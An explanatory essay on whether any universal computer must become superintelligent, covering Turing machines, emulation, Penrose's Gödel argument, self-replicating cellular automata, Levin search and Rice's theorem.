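# Can any universal computer become superintelligent? What intelligence needs besides computation

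## The question and the terms it uses

A universal computer is a machine that can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough memory. Ordinary laptops and phones are universal computers, apart from their limited memory. Such a machine can therefore run a program for superintelligence, if one exists. A stronger claim is that any universal computer will become intelligent if it simply runs for long enough. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both draw on the theory of computation, which the British mathematician Alan Turing helped to found in the 1930s.

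Suppose the same universal computer is set up in three ways. Its memory is blank in the first, holds a program that counts upwards forever in the second, and holds a superintelligent program in the third, one that does better than any human expert at tasks such as proving theorems and diagnosing illnesses. The chip and the size of the memory are the same in all three. The number of operations per second can also be the same, even when the memory is blank, because on some chips zero is the code for "do nothing" and the chip steps through an empty memory at full speed. Yet only the computer with the superintelligent program is a candidate for intelligence, and the only difference is what its memory contains.

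### Turing machines and universal machines

In 1936 Turing wanted an exact account of what a person can work out by following fixed rules. He described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, with an endless tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The machine's rules determine, from the current state and the symbol under the head, which symbol to print, which way to move along the tape, and which state to enter next. The finite list of these rules is the machine's program.

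The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example of a Turing machine with two states. In state 1 the machine prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it prints 1, moves right and returns to state 1. If it starts on a blank tape, it prints 010101 and so on without end. Its table has four rules, but the machine never uses the two for reading a 1 because it only moves onto blank squares.

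Engineers in 1936 thought of using a different machine for each purpose, according to the historical article *Alan Turing*. Turing showed that one machine is enough. His universal machine simulates another machine, the target, using a tape divided into two regions. One region holds the target's rules, written as a string of symbols. The other holds a running record of the target's tape, head position and state. The universal machine reads the latest entry in the record, finds the rule that fits the current state and symbol, uses it to write the next entry, and repeats. These steps require only finding, comparing, copying and erasing symbols.

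The trick depends on writing rules and data in the same notation. In Turing's code, state number *i* becomes the letter D followed by *i* As, and symbol number *j* becomes D followed by *j* Cs. Each letter then becomes a digit. The rule "in state 2, on reading symbol 0, print symbol 1, move right and enter state 1" becomes DAADDCRDA, then 311332531. Joining all of a machine's rules together turns its entire program into one long number. A superintelligent program, if there is one, is also such a number, and loading it means writing that number into memory in place of another.

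Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis that if a definite procedure can solve a problem, some Turing machine can solve it too. If the thesis is true, a universal machine can compute anything that any machine can compute. The thesis does not establish whether intelligence is one of those things.

### Emulation, virtual machines and the limit of memory

Emulation is the reproduction of one machine's behaviour by another, step by step, using some extra time and memory. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, illustrated the idea with a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second, has a lever that can stop it, and lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A short table describes everything the wheel can do, so a digital computer that holds the table can mimic the wheel. The same is true of any machine that jumps between definite states, however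 many states it has. The computer does more work than the machine it mimics, because it must look up each step in the table and copy it out. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "emulation" a little more loosely for brains, to mean a simulation of the internal processes detailed enough to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. Unlike the emulated wheel, an emulated brain is not expected to match the original exactly.

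A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software on another computer, called the host. It need not be universal even if the host is. A laptop can imitate another laptop, which is universal within the limits of the memory set aside for it, or a pocket calculator, which can only do arithmetic however powerful the host is.

Strictly, no physical computer is universal, because its memory is finite. Turing's definition assumes an endless tape and unlimited time, so a function can count as computable however much memory and time it needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Turing estimated that the computer then working at Manchester could store about 165,000 binary digits, which gives it roughly 10 to the power of 50,000 possible states. No program could count through them all at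 any realistic speed, but a program longer than 165,000 digits would not fit in the machine. The usual remedy is to imagine adding memory whenever a computation needs it, and in this sense a laptop is universal except for its limited memory.

### Superintelligence and raw compute

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human being in all intellectual activities. Chalmers defines a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This report uses a definition close to Good's, in which a superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. All three definitions assume that the intelligence of very different systems can be compared. Chalmers makes this assumption openly, and a sceptic could reject it. Whether such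 a system would be conscious is a different question from whether it would be intelligent, and Chalmers keeps the two apart by measuring intelligence only by behaviour.

Raw compute is the number of operations and the amount of memory available, whatever a program does with them. The blank, counting and superintelligent computers have the same raw compute by construction.

How far speed should count towards intelligence is not fully settled. Chalmers treats the two as conceptually independent, so making a system faster, with no other relevant change, does not make it more intelligent. This is clearly right for the counting program, since a chip a thousand times faster only lets it count a thousand times higher in the same time. The claim is harder to accept without reservation for the superintelligent program. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* lists quickness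 as a further cognitive virtue, and a program that needed ten thousand years to find a brilliant chess move would lose every tournament game on time. A definition based on performance therefore has to include a time limit, whether generous or strict. Without a deadline, any universal machine with enough memory is sufficient, even a steam-driven one. Hardware matters once there is a deadline, because a machine that could run the program in principle may be too slow to be useful.

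### Objectives and selection bases

Calling one answer better than another requires an objective, which is an ordering of outcomes from worse to better. An objective can be used to judge a system from outside, as an examiner's marking scheme is, and it can also steer a system, as when a chess program chooses moves that lead towards a win. It can be used to judge a system without steering it. If an examiner marks the counting program's output as answers to a mathematics paper, the program will fail, but the marks will have no effect on what it prints next.

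An objective is not enough to make something intelligent. A room thermostat in effect ranks temperatures, turning the furnace on and off to stay within the preferred range. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats the philosopher John Searle's example of water that "tries" to reach the bottom of a hill by the line of least resistance. If water has an objective, nearly everything does. A more promising idea is that intelligence needs an objective and much else. Formal measures of intelligence build on this idea by scoring how well a system does across many tasks.

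In this report, a selection basis is whatever makes some programs or states persist, or be kept, over others. The term is broader than "objective" because it also covers cases where nobody has ranked anything. A designer may set the selection basis. For example, an engineer who trains a game-playing program with a reward for each win keeps the changes that bring more wins. It may also arise from the process itself, without a designer. Animals that leave more surviving young pass on more of their traits, though no one has written down a score. The term does not imply that the thing selected has any aim of its own.

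The connection between the two notions is open to argument. Lewis (2013), in *Thoughts On The Relationship Between Life and Intelligence*, holds that a system must have goals to be intelligent, and that in a universe without purposes, goals can emerge only through living systems and natural selection. For instance, a system with the goal of its own survival is more likely to be around later. Lewis later admitted being carried away by evolution and self-organising systems, and kept the argument only as one interesting framework. The argument combines a claim about what intelligence is, that it needs goals, with a claim about history, that goals come from natural selection. A reward chosen by an engineer fits the historical claim only indirectly, because evolution produced the engineer.

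### Existence, emergence and substrate

We can now state the two ideas from the start exactly. The existence claim is that some program is superintelligent and any universal machine with enough memory can run it. The emergence claim is that any universal machine will become intelligent if it runs for long enough.

Turing asked a question of the first kind in 1950. His test was the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He asked whether some imaginable digital computer would do well at it, and said explicitly that he was not asking whether all digital computers would, or whether the computers of his day would. Because of universality, he could then ask the question about any single computer, which would need to play satisfactorily given adequate storage, sufficient speed and "an appropriate programme".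 The programme is a separate requirement, since adding storage and speed does not produce it.

The logical gap between the claims is a matter of "some" and "every". Write U for a universal machine with as much memory as it needs:

- Existence: there is *some* program *p* such that U, running *p*, is superintelligent.
- Emergence: for *every* program *p* that U may start with, there is a time after which U is intelligent.

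Suppose the existence claim is true and U is loaded with the small table that prints 0 and 1 in turn. However long U runs, it will only keep alternating between 0 and 1, because the rules allow nothing else. The existence claim is still true of this machine, since someone could stop it, write a different number into the store and start the superintelligent program. But the emergence claim is false of it, so the existence claim does not entail the emergence claim.

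The same thing happens in systems that look more promising than a row of digits. The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. It is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting pattern. But an empty grid stays empty forever, and many small patterns die out within a few steps.

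A defender of emergence can make the weaker claim that a machine will usually become intelligent if it starts with random contents or has a source of chance inside it. The counting program does not refute either version, and each needs testing on its own evidence, but the program helps show what they would have to add. Turing describes computers with a random element, and his sample instruction throws a die and puts the result into store 1000. If that instruction is added to a program that counts, the machine gains an endless supply of new numbers, each of which overwrites the one before. The machine then has variation but no basis for selection, because nothing in it keeps a six in preference to a two.

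In *Intelligent machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing (1948) discussed "unorganized machines", which no one has organised in advance, and the intelligent behaviour they might show. *The New Machine*, a historical article on Turing's thought, describes the report's central dilemma as a choice between a machine that is a model of discipline and one that has some initiative but risks making mistakes. A universal machine that only follows its table of instructions has discipline but no initiative, and it will execute a pointless table as exactly as a brilliant one.

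Substrate independence is a separate thesis, that a mental capacity depends on the organisation of a process and not on the material that carries it out. Turing argued in this direction from the Analytical Engine, an entirely mechanical computer with a store of wheels and cards, which Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century and never finished. Turing reasoned that since all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, the use of electricity in both modern computers and nervous systems can have no theoretical importance. His argument implies that a given program would do the same thing in brass as in silicon, but it gives no reason to expect that a machine made of either material will have a program that makes it intelligent.

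Substrate independence also does not guarantee the existence claim. According to Chalmers, the physicist Roger Penrose thinks that the brain is a mechanical system but relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build artificial systems that use the same processes. If both are right, a mind could be built from a material other than living tissue, but a universal computer could not run it as a program.

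Discussions of machine intelligence also often confuse two other claims. Computationalism is the view that all thought is computation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "strong AI" for the view that some artificial computation is thought. Many people hold both views, but either can be true without the other. Human thought might not be computation, even if machines had a different kind of thought that was. Conversely, all thought might be computation of a special sort that no artificial machine performs. The existence claim is closer to strong AI, because it requires only that running some program amounts to intelligence, whether or not human brains work the same way. Neither view supports the emergence claim, since "all thought is computation" doesn't imply that computation turns into thought, just as "all whales are mammals" doesn't imply that mammals turn into whales.

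## What the theorems on universal machines guarantee

### The existence claim, premise by premise

The usual argument for the existence claim starts from the human brain, because nearly everyone agrees that brains are intelligent. It has four premises:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. Some program can compute the behaviour that makes a brain intelligent.
3. Some program performs far better than any brain across nearly all cognitive tasks.
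4. A universal machine with enough memory can run any program.

Premise 4 is a theorem, which Turing proved in 1936. The other three premises are assumptions about the world. Premises 3 and 4 entail the existence claim on their own, and premises 1 and 2 are evidence for premise 3. If a program can match a brain, at least one intelligent program exists, and a better one seems a smaller step.

Chalmers supports premise 1 by comparing the brain with the rest of the body. Every organ appears to consist of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. A dualist who holds that a non-physical mind helps steer the body would disagree. Chalmers also predicts that engineers will become able to emulate a brain, probably within centuries. The existence claim doesn't depend on this prediction, since a program can exist even if nobody ever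 finds it.

Premise 2 depends on physics. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computation, thinks physics establishes it. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he appeals to what he calls the universality of computation. He means that, given enough time and memory, some program on a general-purpose computer can imitate, to any level of detail, everything the laws of physics require objects to do. A brain is a physical object, so some program can imitate it.

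It is less clear that this principle is a theorem. Deutsch holds that it follows from the known laws of physics. Quanta Magazine (2015) says only that one could imagine deducing it from those laws, and draws conclusions that hold only if it is true. *Why no AGI?*, a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, says that what Deutsch proved in the 1980s seems to concern quantum computers, and so a broader notion of computation than Turing's.

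Quantum computers compute no function that ordinary computers cannot, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by keeping a list of numbers that describes its state. The list doubles in length with every quantum bit. For 300 quantum bits it has about 10 to the power of 90 entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If brains relied on large-scale quantum computation, premise 2 would still hold, but a simulation could need an impractical amount of memory. The premise fails only if brains use some process that no computer can approximate.

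Penrose thinks that they do. His argument, which he developed at length in 1994, uses a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Given a formal system F, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to build a sentence that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true. Penrose supposes that F is a program that generates every mathematical truth a human mathematician could establish. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true, although F cannot prove it. F therefore does not capture all of the mathematician's abilities, and since F could be any program, Penrose concludes that no program can.

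The argument's weak point is its assumption that F is consistent. The reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, its sentence is true, and F can prove that conditional as well. To go beyond what F can prove, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. But F is a program that models an entire human mathematician, mistakes included, and nobody could establish its consistency by looking it over. Turing made the related point in 1950 that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of the limits that apply to machines. Penrose's argument also requires a physical process that does something uncomputable. Deutsch reports that he and most researchers in the quantum theory of computation do not find quantum or "hyper-quantum" processes a plausible source of the brain's abilities, but he gives no reasons in the essay, so this is only a report of expert opinion.

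Even if Penrose is right, the existence claim could still be true, because a superintelligent program need not copy a brain. It would have to reach the same results by a different method, and it would fail only at tasks that require an uncomputable step.

Conscious Entities offers a different argument against premise 2. Before anyone can apply a rule, it argues, they must recognise the things the rule applies to. If recognition also followed rules, applying those rules would require further recognition, and so on without end. It concludes that no algorithm can recognise things. A reader of the blog replied that the regress can stop at something hardwired, which seems right. The light sensor in a street lamp switches the lamp on at dusk without first recognising that it is dusk, and a program can build more elaborate recognition out of many such simple responses.

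Even if premises 1 and 2 are true, the argument still needs premise 3. Given the first two, one program could hold emulations of the world's best mathematician, best diagnostician and so on, and send each question to the right one. It would match the best human at every task, but a superintelligence has to do far better. Chalmers expects more to be possible because human processing is unlikely to be close to the physical limits. That is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a derivation.

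Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, rejects one strong version of premise 3. Some people worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, could become so good at thinking that humans would be like insects beside it. Deutsch replies that all thinking is computation and any universal computer can emulate any other, so human brains can think anything an AGI can, within limits of speed and memory that technology can equalise.

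But being able to emulate a program is different from having its abilities. A clerk with a pencil and enough paper can carry out a superintelligent chess program line by line and arrive at brilliant moves, yet play no better the next day without the instructions. Deutsch's argument shows that a brain could run the better program, slowly and with help, but not that what the brain already does is as good.

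The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast raised a similar point with Deutsch, asking whether Americans in the lowest level of a national literacy survey could create the theory of quantum computing. Between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans fall in that level, where people cannot do such things as total a bank deposit slip. Differences in speed and memory alone seem unlikely to explain so wide a gap in ability, though schooling may explain much of it.

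### What emulation preserves and what it costs

The theorem behind premise 4 is exact about what carries over from one machine to another. For every machine M there is a program *p* such that the universal machine U, given *p* and any input *x*, produces the output that M would produce:

U(*p*, *x*) = M(*x*)

If M never stops on some input, neither does U. So emulation preserves input-output behaviour, but not necessarily running time or energy use. It also doesn't make a program more intelligent, so a counting program will still only count under any number of layers of emulation.

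A universal machine can imitate another machine with only a modest slowdown. A standard construction lets a universal machine with several tapes reproduce T steps of another machine in about T × log T steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on the machine it imitates. A million steps become roughly twenty million before multiplying by the constant. The universal machine also needs memory for the other machine's rules and for its own bookkeeping.

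Some universal machines are much slower than others. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, recount that some early designs for very small universal machines worked through an intermediate system that made simulation time grow exponentially. Many researchers came to believe that small machines had to be this slow, until Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a way to do the same simulation in polynomial time. If the time grows as the square of the number of steps simulated, emulating 100 steps takes about 10,000 steps. If it doubles with each step simulated, emulating 100 steps takes about 10 to the power of 30, which is too many to finish in practice even though the machine is universal.

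An emulation also needs a translator at each end. An encoder E turns the problem into a starting state of the physical system, and a decoder D turns a later state back into an answer. If T is one step of the computation and f is one step of the physical system, the two match when

D(fⁿ(E(*x*))) = Tⁿ(*x*) for every number of steps *n*.

The equation is too easy to satisfy if the encoder and decoder can be arbitrarily complex. For example, a wall clock would count as playing chess if the decoder ignored the time and got each move from a chess program. Cotler and colleagues therefore require the encoder and decoder to be computationally simpler than the computation they attribute to the system. With this restriction, a system can't count as universal just because the encoder or decoder does the computing.

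### Why running for longer is not enough

Three bits of memory are enough to refute the emergence claim for finite machines. Take a closed, deterministic machine, which receives nothing from outside and whose present state fixes its next state. With three bits it has 2³ = 8 possible states, which we can number 0 to 7. Let the rule be to square the number, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 8. Starting from 0, the machine goes through

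0, 1, 2, 5, 2, 5, 2, 5, …

The machine reaches state 2 for the second time at step 4. Since the same state always has the same successor, it repeats the same sequence from then on. No state leads to 3, 4, 6 or 7, so a machine that starts at 0 will never visit them, however long it runs.

The general argument has the same form. A machine with *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states. After 2ⁿ steps it has passed through 2ⁿ + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so it must have repeated a state, and it loops from then on. A 3-bit counter that adds 1 at each step and returns to 0 after 7 takes all eight steps to repeat a state, so the bound cannot be lower.

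A closed, finite machine therefore can't keep producing new behaviour forever just by running longer. If a closed machine with n bits has done nothing intelligent within its first 2ⁿ steps, it never will. This limit has little practical use for large machines. At a billion steps a second, a 64-bit machine might take 585 years to repeat itself, and a laptop might take longer than the stars will last. Repetition isn't a sign of stupidity either, because a superintelligent program in a closed, finite machine would also repeat itself eventually.

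The argument does not apply to a machine with a keyboard, a network connection or a source of random noise, because its current state alone no longer determines the next one. It also does not apply to a machine with unlimited memory, which can count upwards forever without repeating a state. But the emergence claim fails for such a machine too, because a universal machine can run every program, including one that only counts forever.

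A counter with a long enough register will eventually hold the exact string of digits that encodes a superintelligent program, but it will then add 1 without running that program. A program that stopped to run each string, in turn or a little at a time, would be searching rather than just counting.

### Universality without self-replication

Brains evolved, and evolution needs things that copy themselves. A more careful defender of emergence might therefore make the weaker suggestion that every universal system at least makes self-replicators possible, and that natural selection can then produce intelligence.

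The mathematician John von Neumann gave this hope its best support in the 1940s. He worked with cellular automata, grids of cells that all update at once by a fixed local rule, as in the Game of Life. In an automaton with 29 states per cell, he designed a pattern that reads a description on a tape and builds whatever the tape describes. The pattern uses the tape twice, first as instructions to follow and then as text to copy into the offspring. If the tape describes the pattern, it builds a working copy of itself. Later estimates of its size range from 50,000 to 200,000 cells. Because the pattern also served as a universal computer, it was natural to suppose that universality and replication go together.

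Cotler and colleagues show that they can come apart. They begin by separating two meanings of "universal" for a cellular automaton:

- An automaton is *locally universal* if it can run a universal Turing machine inside a limited region, which may grow as the machine uses more tape. The work of encoding and decoding must stay within a bound that depends on how much tape is in use.
- An automaton is *globally universal* if it can simulate every other automaton of the same or lower dimension over the whole infinite grid, with each block of cells standing for a cell of the other automaton.

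A globally universal automaton is also locally universal, because some of the automata it can simulate run Turing machines. The converse is false, because some reversible automata, which can also run backwards, are locally universal, but an earlier theorem shows that they cannot globally simulate an irreversible automaton.

They also need a test for replication strict enough to exclude cases like red dye spreading through water. They require a bounded pattern that goes through at least two time steps of activity and gives rise to any number of copies, each of which goes through the same activity. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, which is enough for their purpose because an automaton that fails it cannot contain real replicators.

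Their counterexample is a one-dimensional automaton with "non-talking heads". Each cell holds a tape symbol and perhaps an arrow, and a few cells also hold a head, which follows the rules of a universal Turing machine. With one head and no arrows at the start, the automaton is that machine, so it is locally universal. If there are more heads, two further rules keep them from communicating. First, heads that end up side by side halt. Second, a head leaves an arrow in each cell it leaves, pointing the way it went. After it moves right out of a cell, the arrow there points right, towards the head, and the head may come back. If a head is about to step left into a cell whose arrow points left, it cannot have left that arrow itself, so it halts.

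Each head therefore stays between the starting points of its neighbours. If three heads start at cells 0, 10 and 25, the middle one will never leave cells 1 to 24. A would-be replicator placed on a regular background of such heads can disturb only the nearest part of the background on either side, so all the new activity stays within a fixed stretch of tape. A stretch of 60 cells has room for at most ten separate copies of a six-cell pattern, but there must be no limit on how many copies a replicator can make. A lone head on an empty tape has no neighbours to confine it and can print the same string again and again. But copies must be active to pass the test, and these strings are inert because nothing in this automaton changes unless a head is there to change it.

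Cotler and colleagues argue that this is consistent with the fact that every universal language has quines, programs that print their own source code. A quine copies a description but not the machine that does the copying. In their automaton, a head can copy any amount of tape but cannot make another head. They compare this with a cell that can read its DNA and build proteins but cannot divide.

Their main theorem shows that every globally universal automaton can support universal self-replicators, which are patterns that can perform any computation and also copy themselves, and that every automaton that supports these is locally universal. Neither implication holds in reverse, because certain reversible automata support such replicators without being globally universal, and the non-talking heads are locally universal without supporting any.

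Nobody has proved whether Rule 110, a famous automaton, supports universal self-replicators. Rule 110 is a single row of black and white cells. A cell is black at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is black now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all black. The rule is locally universal, and Cotler and colleagues prove that its encoder, decoder and slowdown are all polynomial. They conjecture that it also supports universal self-replicators. A proof that Rule 110 is globally universal would settle this, but whether it is globally universal is also unknown.

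The theorem is about replication and doesn't affect the existence claim. The automaton with non-talking heads can run any program, so if a superintelligent program exists, a single head can run it in a medium where nothing can reproduce. The theorem does undermine the idea that universality guarantees the raw material of evolution, but only to a point, because the single head could simulate the Game of Life, including its replicators, as data on its tape. Those replicators would not pass the test, since they would move only when the head reached them and would slow down as they multiplied. They would still be replicators inside the simulated world, and an evolutionary process may need only a virtual machine.

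The theorem also concerns what is possible in a medium, not what usually happens there. Cotler and colleagues only conjecture that, on every sufficiently large Game of Life grid with its edges joined, some positive fraction of starting patterns will eventually produce non-trivial replicators. Such a grid is closed and finite, so one with A cells must repeat an earlier state within 2 to the power of A steps, and any replicators must first appear before then.

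### What universality tells us about minds: Deutsch and Sloman

Deutsch takes universality as proof that AGI is possible and concludes that the missing part is the program. In his essay for the Oxford Martin School, he wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He made that claim before today's large language models existed, but his diagnosis does not depend on it. He thinks the obstacle is philosophical. In his view, the ability to create new explanations sets people apart. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that they do this by conjecture and criticism, guessing and then removing errors. He thinks faster computers will not help until someone understands that process well enough to program it.

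He adds that the missing idea may be small. He reasons that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the effect of a small genetic change can depend on what the two species already share, just as a one-line change to a large program may be useless without the rest of the code. An engineer who starts from a blank memory has to supply the shared part as well.

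Deutsch also denies that programmers can create an AGI by setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He accepts this method for chess, where every improvement since Turing's first design has come from better restricting the search to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. But an AGI could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a new game. He argues that objectives are ideas like any others, which a thinker creates and revises. This counts against a fixed objective imposed from outside, but the thinker still uses criticism to keep some conjectures and discard others, so criticism is a selection basis in the sense used here. Conscious Entities points out that any set of circumstances may allow infinitely many conjectures, and Popper's account still has to explain which to consider first.

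His account of prehistory also counts against the emergence claim. He thinks early humans already had brains capable of creative thought but produced almost no innovation for hundreds of thousands of years, because their cultures rewarded faithful imitation and suppressed anything new. This history is speculative, but if it is right, even a machine that already has a suitable program can go a very long time without producing much.

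The philosopher Aaron Sloman draws almost the opposite lesson from the same theorems. In *Beyond Turing Equivalence* (1996), he argues that the only well-defined notion of computation is whatever a Turing machine or its equivalent can generate, and that this notion is too general to explain minds. Many computations involve nothing mental, and some are abstract structures rather than processes. Saying that a mind computes therefore tells us very little about it, much as saying that a watch is made of atoms doesn't explain how it keeps time.

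Sloman wants instead an account of architectures that would describe a system's parts and how they affect one another. He starts from systems whose internal states can vary independently and have different causal roles, some of them belief-like and others desire-like. A cleaning robot might have one state that tracks its battery charge and another that sends it to the charger whenever the charge is low. Either could change without the other, and the robot's behaviour depends on both. The counting program has no such states. A later paper, *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence* (Sloman, 2002), traces computers back to two older lines of machines, one that automated physical processes and one that performed abstract operations such as arithmetic. He compares computers with brains using distinctions that the theory of Turing machines mostly ignores, such as the one between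 ballistic control, where a system launches an action and leaves it to run, and online control, where it keeps correcting the action along the way.

Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind…*, extend this argument. A Turing machine takes all its input at the start, works alone and prints its answer at the end. Minds deal with interruptions, do several things at once and act in real time, and what they do changes what they perceive next. Petters and Jung liken the Church–Turing thesis to a law that all bricks are equivalent. Such a law would be useful, but no similar law holds for houses, which also have windows and pipes.

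They accept that none of these additions lets a machine compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. At each moment an interactive machine turns its stored state and latest input into an action and a new state, and a universal machine can compute that step as well as any other. It must then keep repeating the step, with sensors to supply the input and enough speed to respond in time. Randomness, also on their list, seems dispensable. Deutsch remarks that an AGI with a random number generator would still be an AGI if a deterministic imitation replaced the generator.

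So Deutsch and Sloman do not contradict each other about whether a suitable program can exist. Deutsch uses universality to show that one can. Sloman objects that universality does not distinguish such a program from any other, and he is right, since the blank, counting and superintelligent computers all satisfy Turing's definition.

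## Finding an intelligent program by search

The emergence claim is strongest for a machine that runs every program as well as counting through their codes. If a superintelligent program exists, this machine will eventually run it, even if whoever set up the machine has no insight into intelligence.

### Running every program in turn

Such a machine can't finish each program before starting the next, because many programs never stop, and the first of these would block all the rest. The remedy is dovetailing, which means running a little of each program in turn. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a simple schedule. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second step of those left over, program 3 gets every second step of what then remains, and so on. The order is

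1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 5, …

Program number *k* gets one step in every 2ᵏ, so every program runs. Program 20 runs about a million times more slowly than it would alone.

Suppose program 1,000 is an excellent diagnostician, and a doctor types in a patient's symptoms and asks whether the patient has pneumonia. Some programs print "yes", some print "no", and most print gibberish or nothing. The machine doesn't pick out program 1,000 or act on what it prints, so the doctor can't tell from the outputs which answer is right.

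If a superintelligent program exists, the machine does run it, as a defender of emergence can point out. But the machine as a whole still solves nothing, and it runs that program only because someone loaded a dovetailing program.

### Levin search

The missing part is a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a candidate program or answer is good enough. In the 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin combined dovetailing with a verifier in a method now called universal search or Levin search. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) introduces the idea with two algorithms. If you don't know which will solve your problem faster, you can run both at half speed and stop when either has the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

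Levin search extends this to all programs and gives short ones more time. Take the problem of finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. The verifier multiplies any two numbers a program prints and compares the result with 8,051. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with phase 1.
2. In phase *i*, run every program of at most *i* bits for 2 to the power of (*i* − length) steps.
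3. Pass whatever each program prints to the verifier.
4. Stop if the verifier accepts an answer. Otherwise go on to phase *i* + 1.

In phase 12, a 10-bit program gets 4 steps and a 12-bit program gets one. By phase 20 the 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps. If it needs exactly that many to find 83 and 97 and have them checked, the search ends there. Phase 20 takes at most about a million steps in total, provided that no program's code is the beginning of another's, and all the earlier phases together take at most another million. The search therefore takes about two thousand times as long as the 10-bit program would alone. In general, apart from a small factor,

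search time ≈ 2 to the power of length × running time,

where the running time includes the check.

The person running the search doesn't need to know the successful program, or even its length. The slowdown factor also stays the same however large the number to be factorised, so for large enough problems Levin search takes at most a fixed multiple of the time the best possible method takes. In *The New AI*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber is surprised that many books on search algorithms don't mention Levin search. They probably leave it out because the multiple is so large, which *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) identifies as the limit on using the method in practice.

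Suppose a computer can test 10¹⁸ candidate programs a second. This is generous, because a leading supercomputer does about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, and testing one program takes many operations.

| Length of program | Number of candidates | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about a millisecond |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40,000 years |
| 300 bits | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 2 × 10⁷² seconds |

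The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Three hundred bits is only about 43 characters of program text, at seven bits a character. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer a million times faster can search programs only 20 bits longer in the same time.

Nobody knows how short a superintelligent program could be. It might be surprisingly short if it could run for long enough, but that wouldn't make the search feasible, because the search time depends on the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. A 50-bit program that needs 2²⁵⁰ steps takes as long to find as a 300-bit program that needs one step.

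Verifying candidates is also difficult. A program that only prints "83, 97" passes the test for 8,051 but can't factorise anything else. To find a program with a general skill, candidates have to be tested on enough problems that a list of the answers would be longer than a method for working them out. Tasks that involve chance also need repeated trials. It takes about ten thousand card games to distinguish, fairly reliably, a program that wins 51 per cent of them from one that wins half. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), which adapts Levin search to such tasks, notes that the original method assumes a quick way of verifying candidates.

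Hutter's 2002 paper describes an algorithm that avoids the need for a quick check. It searches for mathematical proofs that a program meets a formal specification within a certain time, and runs the fastest program it has found so far. For large problems, it takes about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof. But it also has a fixed start-up time, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof. As Hutter says, the algorithm is no help at all with poorly specified problems. "Far exceeds the best human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks" is poorly specified in this sense, because no program could check it as it stands.

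### Why candidates have to be run

Rice's theorem rules out a general method for reading each candidate's code and discarding the hopeless ones without running them, which would save a great deal of time. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

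The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H could always answer this question correctly. Someone could then write a program D that reads the code of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. D runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When D reads its own code, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

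No detector can tell from the code alone whether any given program gives superintelligent answers either, because it would solve the halting problem. Given a program S that gives such answers and any program T, we can write a combined program that runs T first and then, if T halts, behaves exactly like S. The combined program gives superintelligent answers if T halts and no answers if it doesn't, so the detector could be used to determine whether T halts.

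*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) concludes from Rice's theorem that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. This goes further than the theorem, which rules out a single method that works for every program. An examiner may still recognise a particular program by its results. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) also disputes the conclusion, arguing that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether we can decide if a machine has a trait such as intelligence. The theorem doesn't cover speed, for example, since two programs can give identical answers at very different speeds.

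A time limit makes it possible to determine whether a program passes a given exam. If the limit is a billion steps, the program can be tested by running it for that long and marking the exam. Levin search relies on this by giving each phase a time limit. Proofs about programs can replace some of the running, but an exhaustive search for proofs also takes a lot of computation.

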